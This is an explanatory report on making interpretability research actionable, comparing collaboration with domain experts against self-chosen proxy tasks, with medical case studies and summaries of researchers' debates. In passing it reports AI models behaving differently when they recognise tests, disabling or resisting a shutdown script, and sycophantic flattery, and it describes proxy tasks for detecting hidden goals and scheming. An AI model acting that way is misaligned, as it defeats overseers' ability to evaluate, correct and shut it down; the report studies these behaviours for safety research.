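# How interpretability research becomes useful: working with domain experts and setting downstream tasks

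## What interpretability is and when a result counts as useful

Interpretability is research that explains or analyses how an AI model represents its inputs and produces its outputs. A training procedure builds a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can read those numbers like a program written by hand. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness: people cannot write down everything they want from a system, so no score can measure all of it. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A good score on cholesterol control would hide that gap, while an explanation might reveal it. They also held that many systems, such as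 those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation because their errors do little harm or long use has earned trust.

The field has since grown large, but most of its results have not been used outside it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe growing concern that much of the work has had no practical effect. This report is about how interpretability research comes to change what people outside the field do, and what researchers can do to bring that about.

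### What the methods produce

A single medical case can illustrate the main methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a short case note to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, and asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about. The patient is 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, which the note never mentions. Preeclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

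Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A simple version deletes one phrase at a time and records how far the probability of "visual disturbances" falls. The reader sees the note shaded by score, with "30 weeks" perhaps dark and "nausea" pale. The shading is easy to read, but it doesn't show what the model did with those phrases, or whether it computed anything like a diagnosis before producing the answer.

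One can also do without the opaque model. A generalized additive model (GAM) makes its prediction by adding up a separate curve for each input. For the risk of preeclampsia it might look like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(blood pressure) + f₂(week of pregnancy) + f₃(liver enzymes)

Here p is the probability of the condition, b₀ is a constant, and the training procedure learns each curve f from patient records. Because the sum has no other terms, a doctor can plot f₁ and read off what any given blood pressure adds to the predicted risk. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) uses a kind of GAM called an explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves by cycling through the inputs and fitting a shallow decision tree to one at a time. In a model of pneumonia deaths that *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*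 (2018) reproduces, a history of asthma surprisingly lowers the predicted risk. Asthma does not protect against pneumonia, but hospitals gave patients with asthma faster and more intensive care, and the records reflected that care. A GAM does need a table of meaningful inputs, however, and cannot read a free-text note or write a reply.

The remaining methods use the network's internal computations. As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in them. To build one here, a researcher would record the activations for many case notes, mark which patients had preeclampsia, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on notes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

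A probe also finds only what its maker thought to look for. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because they hoped for a fuller list of what a model represents. Single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active "features" out of a very large number, ideally with one meaning each. (In feature attribution, a feature is a part of the input.) Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE with 30 million features, and labelled features by reading texts on which they were active. Some of the features active on the case note respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", so the activations contained the diagnosis even though the note did not name it. Researchers now dispute whether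 neurons need this untangling. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence for tangled neurons, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. One common way to make a steering vector for preeclampsia is to take the average activations on notes about preeclampsia and subtract the average on notes about other conditions. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suppressed their group of preeclampsia features, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Unlike a probe alone, this provides evidence that the features helped cause the original answer.

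A circuit shows how such pieces feed into one another. In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced, features for the patient's condition and symptoms feed the preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing by far the most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features then feed features for the signs that would confirm the diagnosis, including the model's two top answers. Features for bile duct and gallbladder disorders, a rival diagnosis, are also active. The team traced this circuit in a simplified replacement of the model, which is why the suppression experiment on the real model matters. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the case simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn against treating it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

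Newer tools give their output in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A doctor could read these descriptions without training in the method, but the procedure doesn't explicitly reward them for accurately reflecting how the model works.

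### When a result is actionable

Orgad and colleagues define interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". Insights can be findings, explanations or methods. Actions are decisions that people make in response, and would not have made otherwise. Even if the preeclampsia circuit is correct in every detail, it is actionable only if someone would do something differently because of it.

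That last condition is hard to meet. An explanation that only reassures a doctor who was going to accept the model's answer anyway does not meet it, even if the explanation is accurate. A circuit that only leads other researchers to look for more circuits does not meet it either. Showing that a result meets the condition requires some idea of what people would have done without it, which few studies of a model's internals are designed to measure.

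Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree, along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability.

Work can be low on both and still matter. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns in the text and returns associated content. The paper recommended no action, but later researchers built on the idea to develop model editing, which changes a model's weights to correct a particular fact or behaviour without retraining it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls such exploratory work imperative, and its companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*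 (2026), rates most existing research as low on both.

One example Orgad and colleagues give of concrete but untested proposals comes from Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), whose work on synthetic training data for long texts leads to proposals for training models better but does not validate them. For the pregnant patient, a hypothetical proposal would be software that alerts a doctor whenever the preeclampsia features are active but the model's reply doesn't mention the condition. An engineer could build this from the description, but without testing, nobody would know whether it catches missed cases or only adds to the alarms on a ward.

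*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a concrete and tested case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When an Anthropic team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, but the people auditing the model before its release could no longer trust the 0% result.

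The suppression experiment on the preeclampsia features tests whether the explanation is true of the model. It does not test whether the explanation is useful to a doctor, which is the concern of Orgad and colleagues' second dimension. The two questions are connected, because a false explanation can look convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper calls for researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues see practical use as a further check, because an intervention that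 works on a real problem is some evidence that the finding behind it was not an artefact.

### Who acts, and what they need

A finding that is useful to one person can be useless to another. Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences by the actions they can take and the output they need to take them. The last column below gives invented examples that apply this scheme to the pregnant patient.

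| Who acts | Example of an action | Output they need | For the preeclampsia case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or enhance a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for modifying behaviour | The training texts behind a wrong association |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | Why the model misses the condition in notes full of abbreviations |
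| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; refine a workflow | Explanations tied to the features their field uses | The suspected diagnosis and the findings that support it |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust their own behaviour | A broad rationale in human terms; controls for steering the model | A plain sentence on why blurred vision would matter |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system | How often answers depend on a patient's ethnicity |

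A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the subject, here an obstetrician. "Practitioner" refers more broadly to anyone who builds, deploys, audits or relies on a model in their work. The circuit as Lindsey and colleagues drew it would suit a developer best. An obstetrician might want only its middle step, the suspected diagnosis, and an auditor could do little with a single case. The audiences also depend on one another, since an engineer may learn where the model fails from a clinician who complains of unreliable explanations.

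### The older frame: three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim raised a similar question nine years before Orgad and colleagues. They complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed classifying tests by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level application-grounded, where experts do their actual job. For example, obstetricians would work through cases with and without the model's explanations, and the researcher would count the diagnoses they missed. A shortened version of the task is acceptable if it brings in more volunteers. They also ask for a strong baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies give the strongest evidence but take the most time. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of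 explanation methods for language models, found that researchers in that area rarely ran them.

Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks, and lay people can take part. Participants might read an explanation and predict the model's answer, right or wrong. They might pick the better of two explanations, or work out what change to the case note would change the answer. These tests suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under severe time pressure. But when a volunteer correctly predicts "visual disturbances", this shows only that the explanation conveys the model's behaviour, not that it would improve anyone's care.

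Functionally-grounded tests judge an explanation's quality by a formal measure, such as how few inputs it mentions, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measure tracks something people can use. They also accept them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

Their rule for choosing among the levels is that the test should match the claim. A claim that a method will help doctors needs an experiment with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, whereas a claim that a model is sparser can be tested with a formal measure.

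This frame fits explanations that somebody reads. It fits the Sonnet 4.5 case less well, because the steering vector was useful for changing the model during a test, and nobody had to understand it as an explanation. Orgad and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of result, but the older frame is still more exact about who has to take part before a claim about human benefit is credible.

### Two routes to useful results

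Researchers who want their results to be actionable have two broad options. One is the expert route, which means working with people who know the field where a model is used. In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, a talk at a workshop on actionable interpretability, Wong asked why domain experts have largely stayed away from interpretability after years of research. He answered that they do not know what to do with the explanations, that the exact meaning of the explanations is often unclear, and that they do not match the way an expert thinks. On the expert route, the obstetrician helps decide what needs explaining and in what terms.

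On the task route, interpretability researchers choose a concrete downstream task themselves and measure success on it. A downstream task lies outside interpretability, and an interpretability result may or may not help with it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. Their goal is the safe arrival of much more capable AI, and they would keep a proxy task only if success on it would persuade them that they had moved closer to that goal. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" differently, for a formal measure of an explanation's quality.) Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards nearer-term goals, shifting to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

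The routes tend to attract different people, and this division came up in the debate around a 2025 workshop on the subject. *Is interpretability for control or for science*, a post by a researcher who works on GAMs, contrasts the goal of many newcomers, keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, with the field's more classical downstream tasks.

A project can take both routes. Obstetricians could say which missed diagnoses do the most harm, and researchers could turn the answer into a scored test on real case notes. The researchers could then test whether an alert based on the model's internal features beats a baseline, meaning a simpler method such as asking the model directly whether the patient might have preeclampsia.

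## The case for working with experts and the case for setting one's own tasks

Advocates of the two routes disagree about why so little interpretability research has had an effect outside the field. Those who favour working with experts think researchers lack colleagues who know what to look for, while those who favour setting tasks think researchers lack a way to notice when they are fooling themselves. Orgad, Wong and colleagues also attribute the problem to evaluation, arguing that the field needs better criteria for judging its work more than it needs new methods.

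### Why experts might be the missing ingredient

The dispute surfaced in July 2025 at the Actionable Interpretability workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Someone asked the closing panel how interpretability researchers could show other fields that their work was useful. One panellist answered, half-jokingly, that researchers didn't need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could add more GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted that the matter was more complicated. In a post that month, the GAM researcher objected that the answer seemed to contradict the workshop's purpose.

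The researcher's own argument begins with how people use a readable model to analyse tables of data. They seldom act on a finding at once. They explore the data and run into problems they had not thought to look for, such as the pneumonia model's prediction of low risk for patients with asthma. Somebody then has to recognise the problem, and a statistician may see a discovery in a downward curve for asthma where a doctor will suspect a mistake. The researcher concludes that classical interpretability lacks actionability mainly because it lacks experts. The word "classical" limits the claim to work such as GAMs for medicine and excludes alignment research.

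A language model trained on the medical literature might also flag the asthma curve as odd, but the researcher doubts that such insights are easy to automate. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) supports this doubt. It argues that a general practitioner who points out that an assumption fails for a particular group of patients supplies information that nobody could get by analysing activations. The case for working with experts therefore seems strongest when they know something that is not in the training data, such as how one hospital treats asthma, and weakest when they repeat what is in a textbook.

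The researcher also allows that others can copy a task once somebody has shown that it works, but argues that they need experts to find the next one. The evidence is Wong's talk, which drew on work with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, and the researcher finds it hard to overstate what those five people contributed. This evidence is thin, because speakers tend to present the collaborations that worked, and the researcher doesn't compare them with collaborations that failed or with similar projects that had no expert.

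Wong thinks the difficulty is translation. Researchers had assumed that experts would use explanations once they were built, and he proposes to change the explanations. One proposal is to attach certified guarantees, so that each explanation has a single, mathematically precise meaning. In the case of the pregnant patient with signs of preeclampsia, a shaded case note leaves the obstetrician guessing what dark shading means. With a guarantee, she might learn that the model's answer stays the same as long as the note contains the blood pressure and the week of pregnancy, whatever else is deleted. She can compare that with her own reasoning. Wong's other proposal is a set of benchmarks that score how well explanations agree with expert knowledge. If he is right, an expert who joins a project only to look at the finished shading will not help much.

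Kim (2025), in *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism*, the workshop's opening talk, described the problem with two overlapping sets, M for what the machine understands and H for what humans understand. She called moving things from M to H interpretability, and suggested that bringing the machine's representations closer to human understanding would be better called controllability. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe the same two sets at more length. Their example is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players and AlphaGo won the game, but people have yet to understand the general idea behind the move, if there was one. Hewitt and colleagues regard understanding and control as often two sides of one communication problem. The GAM researcher instead uses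 Kim's distinction to separate two groups of researchers with different aims.

The picture depends on humans and machines having different concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines that surpass people will probably widen this gap. They consider the objection that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since models have already progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and code. They answer that the gap could seem to narrow while machines were still catching up with people.

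A harder objection is that the gap between machine and human concepts may be impossible to cross. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. If a model's important computations rely on alien concepts, the whole project of interpretability may be flawed, and it is only a conjecture that such concepts are few. Hewitt and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that researchers aim for concepts just beyond what the learner already understands. This is why the chess research they cite taught a program's new ideas to grandmasters.

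This makes Kim's picture an argument for working with experts, because they are closest to what nobody yet knows. It also suggests how to test that approach. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that people who have learned a machine concept should be able to predict how it applies to new examples. Where researchers cannot query the concept directly, they can check whether the learner gets better at some task, for example by tracking a chess player's rating.

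However, Wong's benchmarks are in tension with Kim's picture. An explanation that agrees with expert knowledge is one that experts could have given themselves, so it lies inside H. A real discovery might score badly on the benchmarks, and so might an accurate account of a model that reasons badly. Agreement with experts is therefore better evidence that they can follow an explanation than that they will learn from it.

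Working with experts also requires that somebody knows the subject, as obstetricians know what preeclampsia looks like. No profession knows what deception looks like inside an AI system more capable than any that exists, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind most wants to answer questions of that kind.

### Why a task might be the missing ingredient

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team explains why it gave up its former goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own, and had found that researchers easily fool themselves. For example, it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but this score turned out to be hard to interpret.

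The method they now recommend turns a distant aim into something a researcher can measure today. Suppose the worry is that a future AI system might scheme, meaning that it pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The team starts with a theory of change, which is an account of how research could help. In this case, it might help people catch such a system. The team then derives a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future models. Nobody has those models yet, so researchers need a proxy task. They can train a present-day model to have a known hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.

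The DeepMind team tells researchers to find another task if success on the current one would not persuade them that they had moved closer to the North Star. The North Star is the team's main addition to the older advice to try interpretability out on downstream tasks. Success on a downstream task suggests that an insight is true, but the insight can still be unimportant. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that decision theory already supplies a framework for judging whether results are actionable.

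Researchers may follow their curiosity before choosing a proxy task, provided that they pick a setting where useful phenomena are likely to turn up, limit the time they spend exploring, and then look for a task that tests what they think they have learned. The team aims for two weeks. Anyone who reaches the limit without a task should extend it only once, for a fixed time.

In one project that the DeepMind team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through problems step by step, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at backtracking too. This suggested that it could backtrack but was bad at telling when to do so. To test this, they built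 a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this task only after forming the hypothesis, but the result could still have counted against it.

The team starts every task with the simplest method that might work, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe. It did this to find out why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The written reasoning suggested the model was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they stopped investigating. Palisade, a research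 group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models. The team still wants to develop new methods, but only after the standard ones have failed on a task that matters.

Some of these recommendations depend on the team's overriding aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, go well. That aim determines which North Stars count. It is also why the team prefers to study recent, capable models and why it is in a hurry, since it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years. The team accepts that North Stars are less relevant to someone who only wants to understand neural networks, but it holds that the rest of the method still applies to people with other goals. In its view, they should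 also test their insights on objective tasks, and tight feedback matters even if AGI is 20 years away. A hospital, for example, could adopt the method with fewer missed diagnoses as its North Star.

### Can a task mislead the people who set it?

A proxy task can stop tracking its goal without anybody noticing. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, and the DeepMind team raises this concern about its own method. The team gives the example that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", might do very well on a benchmark but fail on a model that deceives strategically. It recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxies by asking how the task could diverge from what they care about and testing on different data. They should adjust or replace a task that no longer tracks the North Star.

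That answer works when someone can see the flaw by inspection. The team found such a flaw in an existing version of the hidden-goal task. The researchers searching for the goal had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which the team doubts would work on a real case. Flaws that nobody has thought of are harder to catch, because the North Star concerns future models and researchers can't measure it directly to compare it with the proxy. The team also does not specify who should check the proxy, how often, or what result should count as a warning. People who chose a task and are doing well on it are poorly placed to find its flaws. The team recommends talking to someone outside the project at the end of a period of exploration, and the same advice would suit proxy tasks. Working with experts has an advantage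 here when the goal concerns the present, since a hospital can count its missed diagnoses and compare them with the score on the proxy.

In a May 2026 post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh suggests that pragmatic interpretability work may neither produce understanding nor improve a chosen metric. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, yet the resulting methods have to compete with simple baselines that skip this work. Researchers then continue whichever lines of work improved the metric, whether or not anybody learned something about the model. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions can include structure that is not there.

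The DeepMind team has an easy reply about baselines, which is that researchers should use prompting if it works better. It also argues that a proxy task can be about understanding itself, such as the hidden-goal task or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. These are good examples, but they do not cover the team's opening case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steered to reduce its awareness of being tested. The team classifies that case as a use of model internals, not as interpretability. Yogesh's worry about which projects survive is a claim about how researchers behave, and neither side offers data on it.

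A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning research for impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from work with more modest aims. The DeepMind team concedes that the objection might be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, and they want some of it to continue. But they argue that researchers already find such work the most appealing, so the next person to choose a project should lean toward work planned for impact.

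The DeepMind team also reports a view that fits poorly with its advice. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before that. Researchers on one project he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything to test. The DeepMind team credits this success to early access to new models and unusually good research taste, and expects many readers to have neither. That is plausible, but it means the two-week limit is a rule of thumb whose value depends on who is doing the research.

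### Curiosity, full understanding and a combined proposal

A few days later, Bau (2025) defended undirected work in *In Defense of Curiosity*, comparing interpretability with glassmaking in Murano, near Venice. By 1600 Murano's artisans were making spectacles, which was pragmatic work of enormous value. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into a telescope and showed Venetian senators ships that they could not yet see by eye. They saw its military potential and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was purposeful, because he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others, and edited the post. This brings his position closer to that of the DeepMind team, which also wants curiosity to start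 somewhere promising, but they still differ over whether a researcher who finds no task should stop.

Bau thinks the most important work helps people know and understand more in a world full of capable AI, and he does not rank pure science first either. His example is the same research on teaching chess grandmasters that Hewitt and colleagues cite, so on this point he supports working with experts.

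Leo Gao of OpenAI defends full understanding, the goal that the DeepMind team abandoned. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares partial methods with debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions all at once. He expects it to matter most for questions that a model's behaviour cannot settle, such as whether the model is scheming. He also expects it to stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will fail. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* similarly describes reading a model's written reasoning as immediately useful but brittle as a sole strategy.

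Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, but he would get it by testing explanations directly. For example, researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and see whether the model still produces the behaviour. He sees rapid progress by this sort of measure. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

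Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, with almost all their weights at zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and his colleagues found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models, and would judge ambitious work like any other, by what it achieves on tasks. A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable at all, since a large model picks up much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. Gao grants that full understanding might be impossible, and reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics his field can devise. He takes this as a sign of how much room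 there is for progress, though one would equally expect those scores if the commenter were right.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to people who doubt the field as a whole. Some think neural networks are too complex to explain. He replies that people built these systems and can inspect them completely, while biologists have neither advantage and still study living things. Others think interpretability has not improved any models. He lists several cases in which it has, including the discovery of "induction heads", components that continue repeated patterns in a text, which led to better designs for another family of models. But he also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. Few would deny that interpretability defined this broadly has helped, and the claim implies little about probes or sparse autoencoders.

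Potts is less confident about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and corrected its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote in August 2025, before the audit of Sonnet 4.5, that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. He recommends that the field diversify away from safety and analyse phenomena that people care about. Diversifying away from safety conflicts with the DeepMind team's choice of North Stars, but both recommendations would suit working with experts.

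Barez wants experts to find the errors and automated tools to fix them. In his proposal, a general practitioner asks a diagnostic model why it gave an answer and receives an account, in medical terms, of what happened inside it. If she spots a mistake, she says so in ordinary language. A software agent then chooses an editing method, changes the model permanently and checks for side effects. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch more errors, and would also count how often it leads them to reject correct answers. He would compare the results with those from no explanation, the model's own written reasoning and generic feature attribution. He describes this as a research agenda, not a finished system.

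He also proposes to treat the outcomes of interventions as ground truth: if an edit fixes the problem, the researchers had correctly identified the part of the model responsible. But an edit can work for other reasons. The DeepMind team raises a similar doubt about Sonnet 4.5, where the steering vector might have induced misbehaviour instead of uncovering it, though the team doesn't think it did. Goodhart's law is a problem here too. In one of Barez's examples, hair colour influences a model's advice about surgery. The agent adjusts the model until a second model, which reads the first model's activations, answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. The agent then verifies the correction by asking the second model the same question. Testing the surgical advice itself would be more convincing.

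Another of Barez's examples shows why experts need to take part. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, but Barez treats jet lag as the more rational and probable diagnosis. Many doctors would worry about a blood clot in the lung, which can kill and is more likely after a long flight. Permanently correcting the model towards jet lag could endanger later patients. A clinician reading the draft would probably have caught the mistake.

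### What each position predicts

The positions lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Position | What one would expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert route, in the version of the GAM researcher and Wong | Projects with domain experts change practice more often than similar projects without them | Experts take part, receive explanations in their own terms, and still do nothing differently |
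| Kim on machine concepts | Experts learn new concepts from models and improve at their own work | The concepts resist translation, or experts learn them and do no better |
| Task route, in the version of the DeepMind team | Tasks reveal which methods work where internal scores could not, and success carries over to newer models | Gains on proxy tasks vanish on later models or in real use |
| Yogesh on the pragmatic trap | Methods that use model internals mostly lose to simple baselines, and the winners explain little | A method beats the baselines because it revealed something about the model |
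| Bau on curiosity | Important applications grow out of work that had no task in view | Most applications come from projects that aimed at them |
| Gao on full understanding | Detailed explanations catch failures that behavioural tests and simple tools miss | Full explanations stay confined to small models, or add nothing to what simpler tools find |
| Potts on the field's direction | Concrete improvements to models accumulate, many of them outside safety | Improvements keep coming from analysis that uses none of the field's methods |
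| Barez on expert correction | Experts catch more errors with explanations, and the resulting edits last without side effects | Explanations make experts more trusting of wrong answers, or edits cause damage elsewhere |

The expert and task routes conflict most directly over projects that have only one of the two. If researchers who set themselves a good task regularly change what practitioners do without a domain expert on the team, then missing experts cannot be the main obstacle. The DeepMind team has overstated the need for proxies if teams with committed experts regularly change practice without a measured task.

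## Case reports from medicine, biology and chess

The evidence for working with experts usually comes from case reports, in which teams describe their own projects. In some of these reports experts explain a model's mistakes, while in others they are supposed to learn from the model.

### A pneumonia model that doctors could correct

The history of the asthma curve in the pneumonia model goes back to the mid-1990s, when a project at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight.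 AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of them revealed the asthma pattern. The rule reflected the intensive care that asthma patients usually received, and Caruana (2017) adds that they also tend to seek care sooner. The model was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed, so if doctors had followed it, they might have sent home patients whom intensive care had been keeping alive.

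A clinician could see the cause because it lies in how hospitals work. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed in 2015 describes each patient with 46 inputs, including age, blood pressure, blood tests and X-ray findings, but none of them records the treatment the patient then received. A doctor who knew where such patients went could supply the missing fact if she was shown the rule in a form she could read.

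The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, though they had not looked inside it. They reasoned that if a simple set of rules had picked up the asthma pattern, a more accurate model trained on the same records had surely picked it up too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without that input, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns unnoticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then treat pregnancy as protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where the researchers could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

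This is a strong example of an actionable result because a finding about one model changed which model the researchers were willing to use. It is less clear how much the asthma rule contributed to the decision. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that the team knew a black-box model was risky for such predictions, so they might have rejected the network anyway.

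Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GAM that also had terms for some pairs of inputs. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, and the 0.843 of logistic regression. So on this dataset, they got a readable model without giving up accuracy.

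The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a curve that an expert could delete or redraw. Deleting a curve does not shift the model's average prediction, because the researchers centre each curve to average zero across the training patients. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause as for asthma but wanted to investigate further before changing the model. The curve for heart rate also looked odd, because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every rate in the normal range as zero.

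The ordinary test score does not show whether the asthma correction is right. Patients with asthma in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective will probably predict their deaths better than a corrected one. A team that judged its work only by this score would have a reason to keep the mistake. The doctor can say that patients with asthma are at higher risk without treatment, but redrawing the curve requires a number, and the records contain few untreated patients with asthma from which to estimate it. Caruana and colleagues describe the correction but do not test the corrected model on patients.

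Later work on such models seems to have improved the method more than it has changed pneumonia care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, refitted the pneumonia data with explainable boosting machines. He also corrected the age curve, which had implausibly shown risk falling after 100, by requiring that it never decrease. Other researchers have applied the same kind of model to pregnancy complications.

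### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

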